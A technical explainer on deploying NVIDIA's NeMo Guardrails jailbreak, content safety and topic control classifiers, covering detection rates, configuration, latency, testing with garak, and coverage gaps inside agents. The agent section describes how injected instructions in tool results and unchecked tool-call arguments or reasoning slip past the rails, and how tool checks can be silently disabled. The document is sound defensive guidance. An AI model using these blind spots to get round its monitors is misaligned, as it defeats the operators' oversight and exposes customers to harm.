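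A test of a jailbreak detector needs prompts that were not in the detector's training data. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, a thesis, found that on average more than 65% of the prompts in popular attack-testing tools were also in the training data of the jailbreak classifiers it examined. Those classifiers included several of NVIDIA's competitors. NVIDIA's detector has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its training data included 126 jailbreaks generated with garak, an open-source testing tool.

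### Blocking a prompt or sending it for review

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. The three tests predict very different results.

| Error rates from | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 957 | 43 | 416 | 70% |
| Held-out data | 781 | 219 | 911 | 46% |
| ToxicChat | 187 | 813 | 238 | 44% |

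At the held-out rates, more than half of the blocked prompts would be harmless. That may be acceptable for a shop, because fewer than 1% of harmless prompts are blocked, the customer sees a polite refusal, and rewording the question may be enough to get an answer. Suspending an account over a single flag would not be acceptable. If jailbreaks were rarer, at 100 in 100,000 prompts, precision would fall to about 8%.

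At the held-out rates, the detector would raise 1,692 flags. Reviewing them by hand is feasible but would take about 28 hours at a minute each, too long for customers waiting in a live chat. It makes more sense to review accounts afterward. If errors were independent, someone who sent five jailbreaks would have a 71% chance of getting at least one past the detector, but also a 99% chance of being flagged at least twice. An ordinary customer who sent five messages would have less than a 0.1% chance of being flagged that often. Real errors are not independent, since one person's prompts resemble each other, but repeated flags are still much better evidence than a single one. An operator could therefore block each flagged prompt automatically and have a person review only accounts with several flags.

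A larger model could also give a second opinion within the conversation. Galinkin and Sablotny concluded that general-purpose LLMs were poor at this task, because gpt-3.5-turbo flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. That conclusion is out of date. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared general models with dedicated jailbreak detectors, though not NVIDIA's. The general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, and a lower median false positive rate. GPT-5 mini, for example, caught 81.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, while the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 72.7% and flagged 58.5%. (Many of the harmless prompts were innocent requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, so false alarms on ordinary traffic should be much rarer.)

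At the prices Waibl and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 mini could check all 100,000 prompts for about $10, but each check took nearly a second. Sending it only the 1,692 flagged prompts would spare almost every customer the wait and could clear many of the false alarms. But to catch the 219 jailbreaks that the detector missed, the operator would have to run the larger model on every prompt.

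## Deploying the services around an agent, and how they have been received

After deciding how to handle flagged messages, an operator has to run the classifiers and connect them to the assistant. The operator chooses a form of access, declares the models in a NeMo Guardrails configuration, attaches them to input or output checks, tests the result, and decides what happens when a check fails, in that order.

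### Access, licences and hardware

NVIDIA offers its content safety model, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety*, in three forms. Each form has different terms, and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence applies to all three.

| Form | Who runs it | NVIDIA's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted trial | NVIDIA, on its own servers | API Trial Terms of Service, plus the Community License for the model |
| NIM container | The operator | Software License Agreement and product-specific terms, plus the Community Model License for the model |
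| Weights from Hugging Face | The operator, with its own serving software | Open Model License |

The hosted trial is the easiest to start because it needs only an API key, but it sends customers' messages to NVIDIA, which a bank's privacy rules may forbid. With the container or the weights, the messages stay on machines the operator controls. The jailbreak detector also comes as a container under NVIDIA's software terms or as a model download, without Meta's licence. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with JailbreakDetect* limits that container to members of its developer programme and subscribers to AI Enterprise, its paid software package. NVIDIA steers developers towards AI Enterprise for production use and offers a 90-day evaluation. VentureBeat reported a price of $4,500 per GPU per year at launch.

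NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* pages for the content safety and topic control models each specify 48 GB of GPU memory. That figure seems cautious, since NVIDIA also tested topic control on a single 40 GB card. The jailbreak detector is far lighter. According to its *Support Matrix*, it takes up 527 MB of disk space, and its embedding model can run on a CPU.

Traefik, which makes network routing software, gives each service its own GPU in its setup guide. The guide estimates that topic control needs about 8 GB of memory and content safety about 12 GB. Both figures look too low, because the weights of either model alone take up 15 GB in the format NVIDIA ships. An operator who runs the jailbreak detector on an ordinary processor needs two GPUs for the other services, and the licences for those cost about $9,000 a year at the launch price, excluding hardware. Traefik also warns that a container can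 take 10 to 15 minutes to start, so an operator who can't tolerate an outage that long should keep a second copy running.

### A configuration with all three services

NeMo Guardrails reads its settings from a file called `config.yml`. This one combines examples from NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* and NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*:

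```yaml
models:
  - model: meta/llama-3.3-70b-instruct
    engine: nim
    type: main
  - model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety
    engine: nim
    type: content_safety
  - model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control
    engine: nim
    type: topic_control

rails:
  config:
    jailbreak_detection:
      nim_base_url: "<address of the jailbreak container>"
      nim_server_endpoint: "/v1/classify"
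  input:
    flows:
      - jailbreak detection model
      - topic safety check input $model=topic_control
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
    parallel: true
  output:
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
```

- `models` opens the list of language models. Each `type` is a label for use elsewhere in the file, and `main` marks the model that answers customers.
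- `engine: nim` tells the toolkit to call the model through NVIDIA's interface, and `model` gives the model's full name.
- `rails` opens the list of checks, and `config` holds their settings.
- `jailbreak_detection` gives the detector's address and the path for requests. The detector is not in the `models` list because it isn't a language model and takes requests in a different format.
- `input` covers the customer's messages. Each line under `flows` switches on one check, and `$model=` picks the declared model that performs it.
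- `parallel: true` starts the three input checks together.
- `output` switches on the content safety check for replies.

By default, the toolkit calls NVIDIA's hosted copies of the Llama models. To use a container instead, the developer adds its address as a `base_url` under the model's `parameters`. Switching to a newer guard model can be just as simple. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* uses nearly the same checks with v3 of the content safety model.

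A second file, `prompts.yml`, holds the list of unsafe categories and the operator's topic rules. NVIDIA's sample rules for a customer service agent include a line that allows small talk. Without it, the model might reject a message that only says thank you. Traefik found that topic control follows direct instructions ("Do not classify...") more reliably than lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. Traefik also recommends setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, because otherwise the same message can get different verdicts.

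### The cost in delay

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test on a chatbot that answered questions from a company's documents. NVIDIA wrote 215 conversations, about 10% of them with more than one turn, and specified how the chatbot should respond to each. A language model then judged whether the chatbot had complied.

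| Checks running | Average time per response | 95% of responses within | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75.0% |
| Content safety | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83.0% |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89.1% |
| All three | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.9% |

The three services added about half a second. Most of that came from content safety, which runs on both the question and the reply. The share of violations that got through fell from 25% to about 1%. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single chatbot and a small set of conversations that NVIDIA wrote itself. NVIDIA also doesn't report how many acceptable questions the chatbot refused, so an operator can't tell what the improvement cost in false alarms. (No count out of 215 conversations or fewer gives the 75.01% that NVIDIA reports for the unprotected chatbot, so the percentages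 are presumably averages over several policies or rounds of judging.)

NVIDIA's product page gives a better-known figure, a 1.4-fold improvement in compliance rate, but doesn't describe the test conversations. The figure can't come from the three-service test, in which the chatbot started at 75% compliance and improved by a factor of 1.32. Even full compliance would have been only a 1.33-fold improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia announces general availability of NeMo tools for building AI agents* (2025) described the 1.4-fold improvement as "1.4x efficiency", although NVIDIA had measured compliance.

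Traefik estimates that topic control adds a delay of 50–100 milliseconds, content safety 100–200 and jailbreak detection 30–50. The three input checks would take 180–350 milliseconds if run one after another, but only as long as the slowest, 100–200 milliseconds, if run in parallel. In parallel, the first check to fail would also end the process. Running them this way doesn't reduce computing costs, because each model still has to process the message.

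Some checks have to run in sequence. If one rail masks credit card numbers and the next should receive only the masked text, the masking has to finish first. NVIDIA also recommends sequential checks during development, because they are easier to debug.

The toolkit can hide almost all of the delay from input checks by letting the main model start its answer while the checks run. If a check fails, the toolkit discards the answer. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an application where 2% of requests are unsafe, so the operator wastes some computation on those requests but answers the other 98% sooner. The feature is experimental and doesn't work when the application streams its replies. It also requires IORails, a newer engine built for speed. The default engine, LLMRails, is slower but supports every type of rail.

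### Testing with garak and with ordinary messages

A developer can start by typing a few messages into the toolkit's chat program. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the system refuses to answer "Which party should I vote for in the next election?" but responds to a request to cancel a subscription. The refusal looks the same whichever check caused it, so it helps to also turn on the log of activated rails, which identifies the check that stopped the message.

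To test the guardrails against attacks, NVIDIA recommends its garak tool, which generates test prompts and looks for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, prompt injections and data leaks. Running garak both with and without the guardrails gives the most informative comparison, since the main model will refuse many attacks on its own. NVIDIA used garak to create some of the jailbreak detector's training data, so a good result on garak's jailbreaks is weak evidence that the detector will catch new ones. Operators should also test with recent jailbreaks from other sources.

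Testing with attacks alone doesn't measure how often the classifiers flag harmless messages. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* advises testing legitimate inputs as well, and gives no general false positive rate because the rate depends on the deployment. An online shop could take 1,000 harmless messages from its support records and run them through the toolkit's `check()` function, which applies the input and output rails without asking the main model for a reply. If the classifiers flagged 12, the false positive rate would be 1.2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 2.1%. A sample of 100 would be too small, because the true rate could be as high as 3% even if the classifiers flagged none of the messages.

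Such a test would probably expose a mistake in Traefik's sample configuration, which blocks a prompt if the jailbreak detector returns "true" or a score below −0.91. The harmless prompt in NVIDIA's sample output scored about −0.99, so Traefik's rule would block it. An operator who copied the rule and tested it only with attacks might not notice the mistake.

NVIDIA recommends repeating the tests whenever the toolkit, the prompts or one of the models changes.

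### When a message fails or a service is down

The usual response to a failed check is a fixed refusal, but the developer can also have the toolkit change the message or only record the verdict. Recording without blocking is a sensible way to try out a new check on real customers, but the toolkit has no single setting for it, so the developer has to write and test that behaviour.

When replies appear word by word, the setting `stream_first: True` sends the customer each piece of text before the output check has finished, so the customer may read something that the check then blocks. Setting it to `False` prevents this but makes the customer wait longer.

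If a guard model crashes or times out, the toolkit either blocks the message (fails closed) or lets it through unchecked (fails open), depending on the engine and the check. A shop might let messages through when topic control is down, since the likely result is an off-topic chat, but a service for teenagers should block them when content safety is down. Developers can test this behaviour by stopping each container and sending a message.

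Older versions of the toolkit may treat content safety verdicts they can't read as passes, a problem that NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list as fixed in version 0.24.0. IORails now also has a separate message for an outage, "I'm sorry, an internal error has occurred," so the application can tell a fault, which is worth retrying, from a refusal.

### What the services see inside an agent

The configuration above covers the customer's messages and the assistant's replies, but an agent does a lot in between. For example, the returns assistant from NVIDIA's launch tutorial looks up the shop's policy and updates the customer's order.

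NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* connects the toolkit to LangChain, a framework for building agents, and runs the checks before and after every call to the main model. This adds delay at each step. The checks cover only the text of a message, but the details of a tool call are in a separate field. In NVIDIA's example, they would miss a social security number in the body of an email the agent sends. The tool's result also goes back to the model without an input check, so malicious instructions in it could affect the agent's next step. NVIDIA suggests checking the final reply, but the agent would already have sent the email by then.

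NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two further checks, which run on IORails. One blocks calls to tools the developer hasn't declared and calls with arguments in the wrong format. The other confirms that each tool result belongs to an earlier call. Both run locally without calling another model, and both fail closed. They would stop an agent from calling an undeclared `delete_database` tool, but not from sending the email if the developer had declared the email tool and allowed any text in the body.

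| Part of the agent's work | Standard configuration | What the toolkit can add |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | All three services | |
| Retrieved document | Not checked | A retrieval rail, on LLMRails only |
| Tool call | Not checked | Tool name and argument format |
| Tool result | Not checked | Match with an earlier call, but no check for harmful content |
| Main model's written reasoning | Not checked | Nothing, because reasoning bypasses output rails |
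| Final reply | Content safety | |

The tool checks are easy to switch off by accident. If a developer misspells the name of one, the toolkit falls back to LLMRails and runs none of them, with only a warning in the log. Adding a retrieval rail also triggers the fallback, so a developer may have to choose between checking documents and checking tool calls. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether LLMRails supports tool checks, since *Engine Feature Support* lists them under both engines. Setting `require_iorails=True` replaces the fallback with an error. The `check()` function doesn't run tool checks, so the developer has to test them with full conversations.

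NVIDIA advises developers to enforce permissions in the application and to treat the model's output as untrusted. These measures probably matter more for an agent than any of the three classifiers. If the returns assistant can update only the current customer's order, a jailbreak that every classifier misses can do only limited damage. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* that NVIDIA was adding hardware and software safeguards to control AI agents.

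### Customers and analysts at launch

NVIDIA's announcement quoted executives from the telecoms software supplier Amdocs, the in-car assistant maker Cerence AI and the home improvement retailer Lowe's. All three praised the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, but none mentioned the new classifiers or gave any results. Lowe's referred to "recent deployments" of the toolkit, which must have started before the announcement. Cerence credited the toolkit with helping to provide "hallucination-free responses", but none of the three classifiers checks facts. The quotes are evidence that large companies used the toolkit, as is NVIDIA's statement that the consultancies TaskUs, Tech Mahindra and Wipro were building it into their products.

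Independent analysts liked the convenience but worried about dependence on NVIDIA. In TechTarget's *Nvidia launches new NIM microservices in NeMo Guardrails*, Karl Freund of Cambrian AI Research called the release "a big deal" because it would help customers build agents with little programming, but said some would not want to feel locked in. Chirag Dekate of Gartner liked that companies could run the services in the cloud or on their own machines, but thought some highly regulated industries might need NVIDIA to do more. David Nicholson of Futurum Group described NVIDIA's offering as a walled garden, and expected that companies would have to deal with that dependence if they wanted to stay competitive.

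The concern about lock-in is fair for hardware, because NVIDIA lists only its own GPUs for the two Llama containers. It is weaker for software, because the toolkit is open source and works with guard models from other companies. An operator can therefore replace NVIDIA's classifiers without rebuilding the application.

None of the analysts reported testing the services. VentureBeat relied on NVIDIA's press briefing, quoted no outside analyst, and reported that NVIDIA had trained the jailbreak detector on 17,000 known successful jailbreaks. NVIDIA's description of the detector lists three training sets with at most 1,852 jailbreaks in total, plus an unstated number from garak. The 17,000 figure may also count harmless training prompts.

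### Later integrations

Two companies have since published instructions for using all three classifiers. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, offers them as a paid extra. Its customers can set each check to "Report" or "Report and block", whereas NVIDIA's own toolkit has no simple switch for recording without blocking. DataRobot also offers a topic check on replies, which the toolkit doesn't.

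Traefik's gateway, which sits between an application and the main model, calls the classifiers directly instead of through NeMo Guardrails. This shows that the services work without the toolkit, but the operator then has to write the blocking rules and may make errors like the one in Traefik's jailbreak rule. Traefik bases some of its advice on "production deployments", which is the closest thing to public evidence that businesses run these classifiers with real customers. Traefik doesn't name the businesses or say how well the classifiers performed.

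Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has adopted the toolkit. Its *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to use the toolkit in the OpenShift AI platform, including at a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. Etikala places the toolkit in front of a banking agent so that developers don't have to change the agent's code. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Red Hat's guardrails with the Jev decision models. The toolkit can run many checks besides NVIDIA's three classifiers, so none of this is evidence that Red Hat or its customers use those classifiers.
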